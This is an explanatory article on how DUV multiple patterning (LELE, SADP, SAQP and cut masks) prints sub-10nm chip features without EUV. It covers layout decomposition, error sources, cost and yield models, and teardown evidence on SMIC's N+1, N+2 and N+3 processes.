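# Multiple patterning lithography and chipmaking below 10nm without EUV machines

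## How one scanner prints lines finer than it can resolve

Multiple patterning is a group of chipmaking techniques that form one layer of a circuit in several passes, because the layer's lines are too close together to print in a single optical exposure. The exposures use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193nm. Chipmakers turned to multiple patterning while its intended successor, extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses 13.5nm light, ran years late, and they used it to make chips up to the generation sold as "7nm". The leading factories have since bought EUV machines but still use multiple patterning. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), part of an industry-wide technology forecast, predicts that both will stay in use, with the choice depending on the layer, the yield and the cost. Export controls bar SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, from buying EUV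 machines, so it uses DUV light and multiple patterning to make processors for Huawei.

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Transistors are at the bottom, layers of metal wires are above them, and short vertical plugs called vias connect one layer to the next. To pattern a layer, the factory coats the wafer with resist, a film whose solubility changes where light strikes it. In the exposure step, a lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a mask, a plate bearing the layer's pattern, and a lens shrinks the image fourfold onto the resist. A developer washes away part of the resist, and a reactive gas then etches the areas left uncovered. Often the gas first etches a hardmask, a thin, tough film that holds the pattern until a later etch transfers it to the layer below. *Lithography principles*, from ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most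 advanced scanners, calls the machine "essentially a projection system". Like any projector, it blurs fine detail.

Engineers measure that detail by pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next, which is one line plus one gap. Half that distance is the half-pitch. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*, the name of a chip generation, or node, once gave the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that controls the current, but around 2000 physical limits began to make simple shrinking harder. Today "7nm" is a label, and the tightest wires in the first 7nm process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had a pitch of 40nm. *The Node Is Nonsense* identifies two meaningful distances: the contacted gate pitch, from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch, from one wire to the next. Multiplying them gives a good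 estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy.

### The limit of a single exposure

The smallest half-pitch a scanner can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML states for the smallest feature size:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the angle of the illumination and the quality of the resist. Engineers can lower k1, but only to 0.25.

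That floor comes from diffraction. A mask with regular lines acts as a grating that splits light into separate beams, and the finer the lines, the larger the angle between the beams. Lines form on the wafer only where beams interfere, so the lens has to catch at least two. The most widely separated pair it can catch enters at opposite edges of its aperture, so wavelength / pitch can be no more than 2 × NA. The smallest pitch is therefore wavelength / (2 × NA), and the half-pitch is half of that, or 0.25 × wavelength / NA. With any finer grating, the second beam misses the lens and the remaining beam lights the wafer evenly, so no resist can reproduce the lines.

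The best DUV scanners are called immersion scanners because water fills the space between the lens and the wafer. The water lets their NA exceed 1 and reach 1.35. At that NA, the half-pitch limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7nm, a pitch of about 71.5nm.

Factories stay slightly above this limit because real illumination has some spread and, near the limit, part of the light no longer helps to form the image. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci*, the product page for a volume-production immersion scanner, lists resolutions of 38nm and 40nm. If these are half-pitches, the pitches are 76nm and 80nm, and k1 is 0.27 and 0.28. Reaching 38nm requires dipole illumination, in which light arrives from two opposite directions. This sharpens lines that run one way but degrades lines that run across them. The 40nm figure is for a four-spot arrangement that works for lines in both directions.

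The lens's NA has not increased for a long time. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) already announced an NA of 1.35 and a demonstrated resolution of 36.5nm. A fluid with a higher refractive index than water might have raised the NA to between 1.55 and 1.6, and *Layout Decomposition Approaches for Double Patterning Lithography* (Kahng, Park and colleagues, 2010) listed such fluids among the open challenges. They never reached production, and even an NA of 1.6 would only have lowered the limit to a pitch of 60nm. The industry's roadmap, ITRS's *Lithography* (2011), put the limit of single optical exposure at a half-pitch of 40nm. By comparison, an EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 has a theoretical pitch limit of about 20nm.

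The formula limits how close together two lines can lie in one image, but it constrains the width of each line much less. A factory can slim a 40nm line to 20nm by overexposing the resist or etching back the line's sides. The slimmed lines are still 80nm apart from center to center, which leaves room for more lines between them.

### From an 80nm print to 40nm and 20nm

The most direct way to add lines between those that one exposure can print is litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). Suppose the target pitch is 40nm, with 20nm lines and 20nm gaps. The designers put every second line on one mask and the rest on another. The factory exposes the first mask at a pitch of 80nm, slims the lines to 20nm and etches them into a hardmask. It then strips the old resist, coats the wafer again and exposes the second mask with the image shifted by 40nm, so the new lines fall midway between the old ones. In the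 last etch, the hardmask and the new resist together serve as the stencil.

Near the resolution limit, the etch between exposures is necessary because resist adds up the light it receives. If the same resist were exposed twice, the bright stripes of the second image would land on the dark stripes of the first, and the total exposure would be nearly uniform. Etching the first pattern into the hardmask fixes it before the second exposure. Kahng and colleagues treat double exposure with a single etch as a separate approach because the two images may interact. A third mask and a third etch would reduce the pitch of the same 80nm print to about 27nm.

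Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) gets its extra lines from a deposited film. The factory prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80nm and slims them to 20nm. It then coats them evenly with a 20nm film by atomic layer deposition, which builds up material one atomic layer at a time. An etch that works only downwards removes the film from the tops of the mandrels and the floor between them but leaves it on the sidewalls, where it is much thicker vertically. A second, chemically selective etch dissolves the mandrels and leaves two free-standing walls, called spacers, for each printed line. The spacers are 20nm wide and 20nm apart, at a pitch of 40nm.

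Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs the sidewall step twice. To reach a 20nm pitch from the same print, the factory makes the mandrels 30nm wide and the first film 10nm thick. The first spacers then serve as mandrels for a second film, also 10nm thick. Dissolving the first spacers leaves four 10nm lines for every line the scanner printed. *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS* (Pflüger, Kline and colleagues, 2019) studied test wafers with larger dimensions, on which SAQP had turned a print at a 128nm pitch into lines at a 32nm pitch.

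| Method | Exposures needed for the lines | Pitch from an 80nm print | Pitch from a 76nm print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 1 | 80nm | 76nm |
| LELE | 2 | 40nm | 38nm |
| Triple litho-etch | 3 | about 27nm | about 25nm |
| SADP | 1 | 40nm | 38nm |
| SAQP | 1 | 20nm | 19nm |

These limits are geometrical, and a factory has to leave some margin for error. They still explain a threshold that recurs in the trade press. SemiWiki, for example, puts the point where DUV needs substantially more multiple patterning at a pitch of 38nm, which is half of 76nm.

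### Cutting lines into wires

This table understates how many exposures SADP and SAQP need because it counts only those that make the lines. The film goes all the way around each mandrel, so each spacer is a closed loop whose long sides run unbroken for the length of the mandrel. A circuit needs separate wires of many lengths, so the factory adds at least one more exposure, with a cut mask that opens the resist where a line should end, or a block mask that covers places where no wire should form.

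Printing plain lines and cutting them afterwards is more complicated than printing the line ends in the first exposure, but it leaves smaller gaps between the ends. Two interfering beams produce long, regular stripes, and a short break in a stripe needs finer detail than the lens can pass. Line ends printed in the first exposure therefore come out rounded and pull back from each other, which makes the gap between them too wide.

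The number of cuts a layer needs depends partly on whether the spacers mark the wires or the insulation between them. If they mark the wires, every loop needs at least two cuts to become two wires. If they mark the insulation, the wires fill the places where the mandrels stood and the gaps between neighbouring spacers. The first mask then defines the ends of half the wires, so the layer needs fewer cuts.

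Each cut has to hit its own line and miss the neighbours. With 20nm lines and 20nm gaps, the best cut is 40nm wide and ends in the middle of the gap on either side, so it can land up to 10nm off centre before it leaves part of its line standing or nicks the next one. With 10nm lines and gaps, the allowance shrinks to 5nm, which has to cover mask misalignment, error in the cut's width and any displacement of the lines. If neighbouring cuts are too close together for the scanner to resolve, the factory has to spread them over two or more cut masks.

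Self-aligned cutting allows larger alignment errors by making alternate lines from two different materials. The etch for each cut removes only one of them, so a cut can overlap the adjacent line without harming it, and the nearest line it could damage is two pitches away. In the 10nm example, the cut can widen from 20nm to 40nm, which raises the allowed alignment error from 5nm to 15nm. But the factory needs a separate cut mask for each material, and etches selective enough to remove one material and leave the other.

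### Dividing a layout between masks

Regular lines are easy to split between two masks, with odd lines on one and even lines on the other. Real layouts also contain bends, short wires and scattered vias, and dividing these is a graph theory problem. *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (Ait-Ferhat, Juliard and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method. Software represents each feature as a point and joins two points when their features are too close to share a mask. It then assigns each point a colour, which represents a mask, so that no two joined points have the same colour. The minimum number of colours is the number of masks the layout needs.

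Suppose features on one mask must be at least 40nm apart. Two vertical wires, A and B, are each 20nm wide and stand side by side with a 20nm gap. A horizontal wire, C, spans both of them, 30nm above their tops. Every pair is too close to share a mask. If A goes on mask 1, B must go on mask 2, and C then conflicts with A on mask 1 or with B on mask 2.

Designers can sometimes resolve such a conflict by splitting a feature into two touching parts on different masks, a join called a stitch. Here, the half of C above A would go on mask 2 and the half above B on mask 1. This does not work because the half on mask 2 ends about 32nm from the nearest corner of B, which is also on mask 2. A stitch helps only if each part is far enough from everything else on its own mask. Even then, as Kahng and colleagues point out, it creates extra line ends that misalignment can pull apart. The remaining options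 are to move C up by 10nm, which takes more area, or to pay for a third mask.

The example is the smallest case of a general rule. Alternating two masks around a closed chain of conflicts works if the chain has an even number of features, but if the number is odd, the last feature ends up on the same mask as the first, with which it conflicts. Two masks are therefore enough exactly when the layout has no odd cycle, and a computer can check this quickly because each choice forces the next. With three masks, every step leaves a choice, and the computer may not discover a bad one until much later. *Layout Decomposition for Triple Patterning Lithography* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2014) showed that the three-mask problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as layouts grow.

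A fourth mask removes some conflicts, but assigning features to masks is still hard to compute. In *Layout Decomposition for Quadruple Patterning Lithography and Beyond*, Yu and Pan (2014) give the example of four contacts that are all too close to one another, which need four masks. This arrangement is common inside standard circuit blocks. The four-colour theorem, by which four colours suffice for any flat map, does not guarantee that four masks are enough for every layout. It covers only graphs that can be drawn without crossing lines, and Yu and Pan found many dense layouts whose graphs cannot be drawn that way.

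In practice this hardness is manageable, because most of a layout is easy to colour. A feature with only two conflicts always has a third mask free, so the software can set it aside and colour it last. With this and two similar shortcuts, Yu and colleagues cut the running time of an exact solver by 82%. An approximate method saved another 42% but left 9% more conflicts. More recent work also tries to put a similar number of features on each mask, so that the masks process evenly. *Unsupervised Graph Neural Network Framework for Balanced Multipatterning* (2025) uses a neural network to propose the colours and a conventional search to repair them. The combination produced conflict-free divisions in work that used layouts from the design-software company Siemens.

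SADP offers fewer ways to resolve layout conflicts. It does not allow stitches, and Yu, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *A High-Performance Triple Patterning Layout Decomposer with Balanced Density*, add that it cannot handle irregular arrangements of contacts. The layout itself therefore has to change. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2014), in *Self-aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement Impact*, tested this on seven blocks of an open-source processor by flipping standard circuit cells or moving them apart until no conflicts remained at their borders. The blocks grew by 3.25% on average. The true increase was probably larger, since the test assumed that the cells had no conflicts inside them and none between their power lines.

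### Where each method errs

The weakness of LELE is overlay, the error in aligning one exposure to the pattern already on the wafer. If the second mask is shifted right by a distance d, every line it prints moves by d, widening the gap on its left and narrowing the gap on its right by the same amount. In the 40nm-pitch example, the gaps alternate between 20 + d and 20 − d nm.

For the NXT:1965Ci, ASML specifies an overlay of 2.5nm or better when the same machine makes both exposures, and 4.5nm between matched machines. An error of 4.5nm would turn two 20nm gaps into gaps of 24.5 and 15.5nm. ASML's page for a newer model, the *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i*, lists 0.9 and 1.3nm, which brings the worst gaps to 21.3 and 18.7nm. Overlay is usually worse than these specifications on wafers that earlier steps have warped. With three masks, the second and third exposures may both align to the first. If they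 miss in opposite directions, the gap between their lines changes by the sum of the two misses. Each exposure also has its own error in line width, so neighbouring lines may differ in width too.

SADP removes the overlay error between lines, because both spacers grow on the same mandrel, but it is sensitive to the mandrel's width. One gap lies where the mandrel stood and is as wide as the mandrel was. The next gap is whatever remains of the 80nm mandrel pitch after one mandrel and two spacers. With a 20nm mandrel and 20nm spacers, both gaps are 20nm. If the mandrel is 2nm too wide, the first gap is 22nm and the second is 80 − 22 − 40 = 18nm. Engineers call this alternation pitch walking. A spacer film that is too thick also causes it. With 21nm spacers, for example, the gaps are 20nm and 18nm. The cut mask reintroduces overlay error. Gao and colleagues found that this error doesn't affect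 edges that follow a spacer, but does shift edges that the second mask defines.

In SAQP, the mandrel and both films affect the gaps. Pflüger and colleagues traced the gap inside the old mandrel to the mandrel's width, the gaps where the first spacers stood to the first film, and the gap between neighbouring mandrels to the width of the original trench.

| Error | Gap inside the old mandrel | Gaps where the first spacers stood | Gap between old mandrels | Line width |
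|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10nm | 10nm | 10nm | 10nm |
| Mandrel 2nm too wide | 12nm | 10nm | 8nm | 10nm |
| First film 1nm too thick | 10nm | 11nm | 8nm | 10nm |
| Second film 1nm too thick | 8nm | 10nm | 8nm | 11nm |

Every error affects the gap between old mandrels, because that gap is what remains of the 80nm after subtracting the mandrel and two thicknesses of each film. A 2nm mandrel error changes it by a fifth, compared with a tenth for the SADP gaps. If the mandrel is 2nm too wide and the first film is also 1nm too thick, the gap shrinks from 10nm to 6nm. The etches between the steps can add further errors. Pflüger and colleagues note that when the lines serve as a stencil for the upright silicon fins of modern transistors, small variations in the gaps can lead to large variations in etch depth.

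## What experiments, cost models and earlier factories showed

### How rough the lines are

Pitch walking makes whole gaps too wide or too narrow. The edges of a line are also uneven along its length, which engineers call roughness. Roughness matters because two wires that bulge towards each other have less insulation between them. Raley, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes*, measured roughness after each step of SADP and SAQP and compared the finished lines with EUV lines at equal pitch. Most of the team worked for Tokyo Electron, which had a commercial interest in multiple patterning because it sells machines for depositing and etching films.

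The team used an electron microscope to measure how far a single edge strays from its average position and how much the widths of lines and gaps vary, and reported each figure as three standard deviations. Noise in the microscope image makes edges look rougher than they are, so the team estimated the noise and subtracted its square from the square of the measured roughness. For line width in the SAQP test, the raw and corrected values differed by up to 62%.

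The SADP test reduced a printed pitch of 80nm to 40nm. Etching the mandrels smoothed their edges considerably. The deposited film then followed the mandrel walls so closely that edge roughness changed little in the later steps. It rose slightly in the last etch, probably because stress in the metal hardmask made the lines wiggle. Line width varied much less once the spacers stood free, because both sides of a spacer follow the same mandrel wall. When one edge shifts left, so does the other, and the width hardly changes. The two sides of a gap are not linked in this way, and gap roughness stayed about the same.

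The SAQP test reduced the pitch from 120nm to 30nm. Roughness fell in nanometres, but the lines narrowed faster, so edge roughness grew as a share of their width. After the final etch, edge roughness was about 10.5% of the line width (roughly 1.6nm for 15nm lines and gaps), line-width roughness was about 6% (0.9nm), and gap roughness was about 12% of the gap (1.8nm). Raley and colleagues cite earlier work in which the insulation between wires became less reliable when long-range roughness exceeded 8 to 10% of the line width. The 10.5% figure also includes short-range roughness, so it does not necessarily exceed that limit, but there is little margin.

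The comparison with EUV depended on the pitch. At 40nm, a single EUV exposure gave smoother edges and more even gaps, while SADP gave more even lines. At 30nm, SAQP had slightly smoother edges and more even lines than EUV, and the most even gaps. Some of SAQP's gaps lie where a first spacer stood, so their two sides match. The EUV resist had to be about 40% thinner at 30nm to keep the lines from collapsing, and etching made the lines rougher, whereas at 40nm it had smoothed them. The team called SAQP "still the front-runner approach" at 30nm.

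The comparison used the EUV resists of 2018 and covered only uncut lines. In 2017 imec, a Belgian research centre, tested cuts on SAQP lines at a 32nm pitch, using one EUV exposure to print the blocks that interrupt the wires. The end of a block could be up to 8nm out of place before it left its own wire incompletely cut or pinched the next one. Local variation used up about 6nm of that, mostly through overlay error and random differences in how photons react with the resist. That 6nm is nearly four times the edge roughness of the SAQP lines in the Tokyo Electron test, so cutting fine lines in the right place was harder than making them.

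### Which method costs less

The cost of the cuts also explains much of a long disagreement about whether multiple patterning is cheaper than EUV. Tokyo Electron estimated how much each method adds to the cost of a wafer. By its estimates, one EUV exposure adds four times as much as a single immersion exposure, and more than any of the immersion methods. Abercrombie, who then managed a software programme at Mentor Graphics, presented the estimates in January 2017 in *Will EUV Kill Multi-Patterning?* Mentor sold tools for splitting layouts between masks.

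These figures appear to cover only the lines. SADP costs less than LELE, which would be surprising if its price included the extra exposure for the cuts. The right-hand column below adds the cuts, roughly assuming that each cut costs as much as one immersion exposure.

| Method | Tokyo Electron's estimate | With immersion cuts added at 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Single immersion exposure | 1 | 1 |
| SADP | 2 | 3 with one cut |
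| LELE | 2.5 | 2.5 with no cuts |
| SAQP | 3 | 5 with two cuts, 6 with three |
| Triple litho-etch | 3.5 | 3.5 with no cuts |
| One EUV exposure | 4 | 4 with no cuts, 5 with one |
| EUV with SADP | 6 | 7 with one cut |

With cuts included, EUV becomes cheaper for the tightest layers. Raley and colleagues count three immersion exposures for such a layer, one for SAQP and two for cuts, and a single EUV exposure could replace all three. Immersion then costs 5, against 4 for EUV. For a layer that needs only SADP and one cut, immersion is still cheaper, at 3. Mark Phillips, Intel's director of lithography hardware, similarly told Semiconductor Engineering around 2016 that EUV had to replace at least three immersion masks, plus other process steps, to be worth its cost.

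The rule depends on EUV printing the ends of the lines in the same exposure as the lines. Fred Chen, writing for SemiWiki, assumes it cannot. At a 40nm pitch the layout needs detail of about 20nm, and he puts the blur of an EUV machine at about 25nm, so he adds a separate cut to the EUV route as well. He concludes that LELE is much cheaper than a single EUV exposure and that four immersion passes are cheaper than two EUV passes. He also cites estimates that LELE uses half the energy of one EUV exposure, and four immersion passes just under 85%. imec thought one EUV exposure could print the whole layout, but it expected small gaps between line ends to be extremely challenging.

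The estimates disagree most about lines at a 32nm pitch. Abercrombie showed estimates from IBM and Tokyo Electron in which the routes that used EUV were among the most expensive. A month later, imec (2017) announced that SAQP with one EUV block exposure would make wafers 20% cheaper than SAQP with three immersion block masks. The number of cut masks can't explain all of this saving, because on Tokyo Electron's scale three immersion blocks cost 3 and an EUV exposure costs 4, which would make imec's route more expensive. Part of the difference is that imec also assumed EUV for the vias. The rest implies that imec assumed a lower cost for an EUV exposure. Using EUV for the lines as well, instead of SAQP, saved only another 3%, so most of the saving came from the cuts and vias.

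The price of an EUV exposure depends heavily on throughput, because the scanner costs the same whether it exposes 50 wafers an hour or 150. An earlier imec model, described in Semiconductor Engineering, calculated the throughput at which EUV would cost the same as immersion at the 7nm node. This was 50 to 60 wafers an hour for the lowest metal layer and the vias beneath it, about 85 for gates, and 70 to 90 for local interconnects, the very fine wiring next to the transistors. Local interconnects would probably need an immersion cut even with EUV. At 150 wafers an hour, EUV was up to 30% cheaper, depending on the layer. The model also included the benefit of EUV layouts with bends, which take up less area than straight wires alone.

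Around 2016, EUV machines in the field exposed 75 wafers an hour and were available 70 to 80% of the time, so they averaged at most 60 an hour. By 2019 they were well past imec's thresholds. Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* gave 125 wafers an hour for ASML's model of the time and 170 for its successor. Higher throughput favours EUV, but these ratings depend on the dose, the amount of light energy the resist receives. With a 250-watt source and a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, the rate was about 105 wafers an hour. Some resists needed a dose of 80, which would cut the rate to 39 if throughput were inversely proportional to dose. The real figure would be higher because part of the time is spent moving the wafer, but a high dose could still remove much of the gain.

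Cost models also differ in whether they count yield and time. Korczynski (2018), in *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches*, compared several routes assuming no yield losses and found similar costs for immersion and EUV. He favoured EUV because it would lose fewer chips and take less time. Liu, Thibaut and colleagues at Tokyo Electron (2019), in *Integrated self-aligned quadruple patterning flow for sub-7nm application*, acknowledged that self-aligned methods cost more and are slower than direct printing.

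The delay comes from the number of steps. Semiconductor Digest lists one exposure, two film depositions, two wet etches and four plasma etches for one version of SAQP, before any cuts. For a whole 7nm chip, ASML counted 34 lithography steps with immersion and 9 with EUV alone. If each extra step and its associated processing took a day, the 25 extra steps would add nearly a month. A longer process also slows improvement, since engineers have to wait for finished chips to learn whether a change worked.

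On balance, the models support immersion for layers that need two exposures and EUV for layers that need four or more. For layers that need three, the better choice depends on scanner speed and yield.

### What factories did while EUV was late

Chipmakers had to choose between EUV and multiple patterning long before anyone could settle which was better. Greg McIntyre of imec told Semiconductor Engineering that a factory fixes its main process decisions about two years before early production. Foundries that wanted to start 7nm production at the end of 2017 therefore had to decide around the end of 2015. At that time, EUV light sources delivered about 80 watts, but chipmakers wanted 250.

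TSMC chose immersion lithography and designed its 7nm process to limit the number of exposures. According to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*, mass production began in April 2018. The five lowest metal layers had a 40nm pitch, close to the smallest SADP can print, and the next five had a 76nm pitch, close to the smallest a single exposure can print. TSMC used SADP for the gates, at a 57nm pitch, and SAQP only for the fins, at a 30nm pitch.

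With the metal pitch held at 40nm, the wires were barely closer together than in TSMC's 10nm process, which had a 42nm pitch. Much of the density gain therefore had to come from the circuit layout. Jones (2016), in *IEDM 2016*, estimated that tighter pitches made the chips only 1.3 times as dense, while TSMC was promising 1.63 times. The rest of the gain matched TSMC's reduction in the height of its standard circuit blocks from 7.5 wire tracks to 6. This is an example of design-technology co-optimization (DTCO), in which engineers change the layout and the process together to gain density without finer printing.

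Samsung relied more on repeated exposures. It used three for metal at a 48nm pitch in its 10nm process and four at 44nm in the 8nm process that followed. Two exposures would have been enough for plain lines, but Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that any other shape needs more. Samsung then moved to EUV for its 7nm process. *EUV Ecosystem Expansion into DRAM Manufacturing* (Snyder, Light and Niroomand, 2021) dates the first phone with one of these chips to 2019.

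Intel's 10nm process, roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7nm, had a minimum metal pitch of 36nm. That was only 4nm tighter than TSMC's, but it was below the 38nm minimum for SADP, so Intel needed SAQP for its finest wires. Volume production began in 2019, about three years later than planned.

In April 2018 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the yield problems came partly from the number of patterning passes and the defects they caused. He also pointed to the process's ambitious target of fitting 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as the previous generation. Intel was introducing cobalt in the wiring at the same time, which added to the difficulty.

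Other factories' experience makes it unlikely that SAQP alone caused the delay. TSMC was using it in volume by April 2018, for fins at a tighter pitch than Intel's wires, and flash memory makers had used it for lines at pitches below 40nm. But fins and memory arrays are regular, so they need few or simple cuts, whereas a processor's wires end in thousands of different places and vias have to land on them. Most plausibly, SAQP contributed to Intel's delay mainly because of the cuts and vias that came with it, in a process that was changing too much at once. Intel has not published defect data that would show how much each cause contributed.

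Memory makers have also kept immersion for longer. In 2021, Micron began shipping a new generation of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, made without EUV, while Samsung was already selling DRAM with a layer made using EUV. Snyder and colleagues, two of whom worked at Micron, found that EUV did very well on irregular wiring but had trouble with dense lines and contact holes, because a dose low enough to be economical left the features too uneven.

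Processor makers moved to EUV quickly once the machines were ready. TSMC used EUV for about three layers in an improved 7nm process in 2019 and for more than ten at 5nm, where one EUV exposure could replace five immersion masks. An analyst quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *What's next for EUV* said ASML shipped 26 EUV machines in 2019 and expected to ship 35 in 2020. Lercel, who worked for ASML, the only company that sells EUV machines, estimated that immersion would need six to eight exposures for a critical layer at 5nm and called this "not at all workable". TSMC could buy EUV machines instead, but some chipmakers cannot. By 2023, SemiWiki reports, Chinese researchers were considering six masks for a single layer at 5nm.

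### What extra steps do to yield

Whether so many exposures are workable depends largely on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Jones reports that in 2016 TSMC compared EUV with multiple patterning for metal and vias on test memory chips and got similar yields. TSMC later found that EUV helped it reduce defects faster in its leading processes. The two findings are compatible because the 2016 test used a process with relatively few exposures per layer.

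A simple formula shows how defects affect yield. If fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, the average number on a chip is its area multiplied by the defect density. The chance that a chip has none is then

Y = exp(−area × defect density)

The table below applies this to a 140 mm² chip, about the size of a large phone processor, and a 600 mm² chip, a typical size for a large AI processor. The defect densities are illustrative values, not measurements from any factory.

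| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 140 mm² chip | Yield of a 600 mm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% |

For the small chip at the lower density, the calculation is exp(−1.4 × 0.1) = 0.87. Raising the density from 0.1 to 0.5 makes each working small chip 1.75 times as expensive and each working large chip 11 times as expensive, because the cost of the wafer is spread over fewer working chips.

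A low defect density per step can cause such a rise, because a chip has to survive every step and the densities add up. If a process with 9 EUV steps has 0.1 defects per cm², and each of the 25 additional steps in ASML's immersion count adds 0.016, the total is 0.1 + 25 × 0.016 = 0.5 defects per cm².

The same formula shows why cost models that ignore yield can make the wrong method look cheaper. If immersion wafers cost 20% less than EUV wafers, that advantage disappears once immersion adds about 0.16 defects per cm² for the 140 mm² chip, or about 0.04 for the 600 mm² chip. Yields of large chips are usually somewhat higher than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster on the same few chips. Chipmakers can also include spare circuits, or sell a chip with its faulty parts switched off.

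## What teardowns of SMIC's chips show

SMIC publishes little about its most advanced processes, so outsiders learn about them mostly from laboratories that buy devices containing its chips and take the chips apart. TechInsights, a Canadian company, identified N+1, N+2 and N+3 this way between 2022 and 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm with a new laboratory in Oregon, published detailed measurements of N+3 in June 2026.

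### Working back from a chip to its patterning

Analysts first X-ray the packaged chip, then remove the packaging and photograph the die, the piece of silicon inside. The photographs show the location and area of each processor core and memory, and small features can identify the manufacturer. To measure transistors and wires, analysts cut very thin slices from the die and put them in a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through the slice. Each slice shows the ends of the wires that cross it. Wires in successive layers run at right angles, so analysts need one cut for the even-numbered metal layers and another for the odd-numbered ones, counting up from M0, just above the transistors.

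Analysts can use the pitch to narrow down the patterning method, because a single immersion exposure cannot print pitches below about 76nm and SADP cannot print them below 38nm. A factory may still have used a more complex method than the pitch required, so analysts also compare the widths of neighbouring wires. Where wires fill the gaps between spacers, pitch walking makes their widths differ. The widths repeat every two wires with SADP and every four with SAQP, because the sequence of gaps starts again at each mandrel. Small, closely packed breaks in the wires suggest that the factory used several cut masks.

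A slice is often less than a micrometre across, so a few unusual wires can distort a measurement. Analysts also can't tell from a working chip how many others on the same wafer failed, what the wafer cost or how many wafers SMIC made. TechInsights expects yield problems with N+3, but it infers them from the tight metal pitch.

### N+1 and N+2

In July 2022, TechInsights found N+1 in a Bitcoin-mining chip from MinerVa. A mining chip repeats one calculation many times and is much simpler than a phone processor. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* therefore described the chip as a possible step towards "a true 7nm process" with compact memory cells as well as logic.

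Whether N+1 deserved the 7nm label was debatable. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, found that its gate pitch and M2 pitch were the same as in TSMC's 10nm process, and that its fins were further apart. But its standard circuit cells were only 6 wire tracks high. Jones put TSMC's 10nm cells at 8.25 tracks, though other accounts give 7.5. At the same pitch, this difference in height alone lets 1.25 to 1.375 times as many cells fit into the same area. SMIC also separated neighbouring cells with a single diffusion break, an insulating strip that takes up one gate pitch instead of two. SMIC relied almost entirely on design-technology co-optimization (DTCO) to reach 89 million transistors per mm², close to the density of TSMC's and Samsung's first 7nm processes.

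TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* reported many similarities with TSMC's 7nm process, and some commentators concluded that SMIC had copied it. Jones pointed out that N+1's pitches were looser than TSMC's, but its diffusion breaks were more advanced than those in TSMC's first 7nm version. These differences rule out an exact copy, but SMIC could still have used TSMC's know-how. Jones took the loose gate pitch as a sign that SMIC was struggling with the transistor. Each gate pitch has to fit a gate, a metal contact and the insulation between them, and shrinking any of these can make the transistor slower or leakier.

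The next process, N+2, appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights attributed the chip to SMIC from features on the die. It first found that the chip's dimensions were smaller than those of SMIC's 14nm process but larger than those of 5nm processes, then used the gate, fin and lower metal pitches to place the process in the 7nm class. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, N+2 was the most advanced Chinese foundry process the company had found that could make everything a phone processor needs, including memory.

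The die measured 107 mm², 2% more than the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5nm process. The two chips held different circuits, so their similar size does not mean that N+2 is nearly as dense as TSMC's process. The Kirin 9000 had three AI cores and the N+2 chips had two. SemiAnalysis's teardown report, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), attributes the reduction to a need to save area.

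Ahmad and Wagner give most of their N+3 dimensions alongside the percentage change from N+2, so the N+2 values can be calculated. The gate pitch is about 63nm, and the metal pitches are about 40nm for M0, 42nm for M1 and M2, and 44nm for M3. SADP can produce all of these pitches. An analysis on SemiWiki estimates from the breaks in the wires that M0 and M1 each took four exposures, one for the lines and three for cuts.

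According to the same analysis, M2 and M3 each took an estimated three exposures, with a variant of LELE called self-aligned LELE. After the first set of lines, the factory deposits a spacer along their edges. If the second mask lands slightly off target, the spacer still keeps the two sets of lines the right distance apart. The two line exposures can also form most of the larger breaks, so a single cut mask is enough for the small ones.

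### N+3 and the Kirin 9030

Huawei introduced the Kirin 9030 in its Mate 80 phones in late 2025. Ahmad and Wagner compared it with the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. N6 is an improved version of TSMC's 7nm process that uses EUV for some layers.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | about 63nm | 57nm | 57nm |
| Cell height | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm |
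| M0 pitch | about 40nm | 32.5nm | about 40nm |
| M1 pitch | about 42nm | 38nm | 57nm |
| M2 pitch | about 42nm | 40nm | about 40nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The N+2 density is a calculation from its gate pitch and cell height, on the same basis as the other two.

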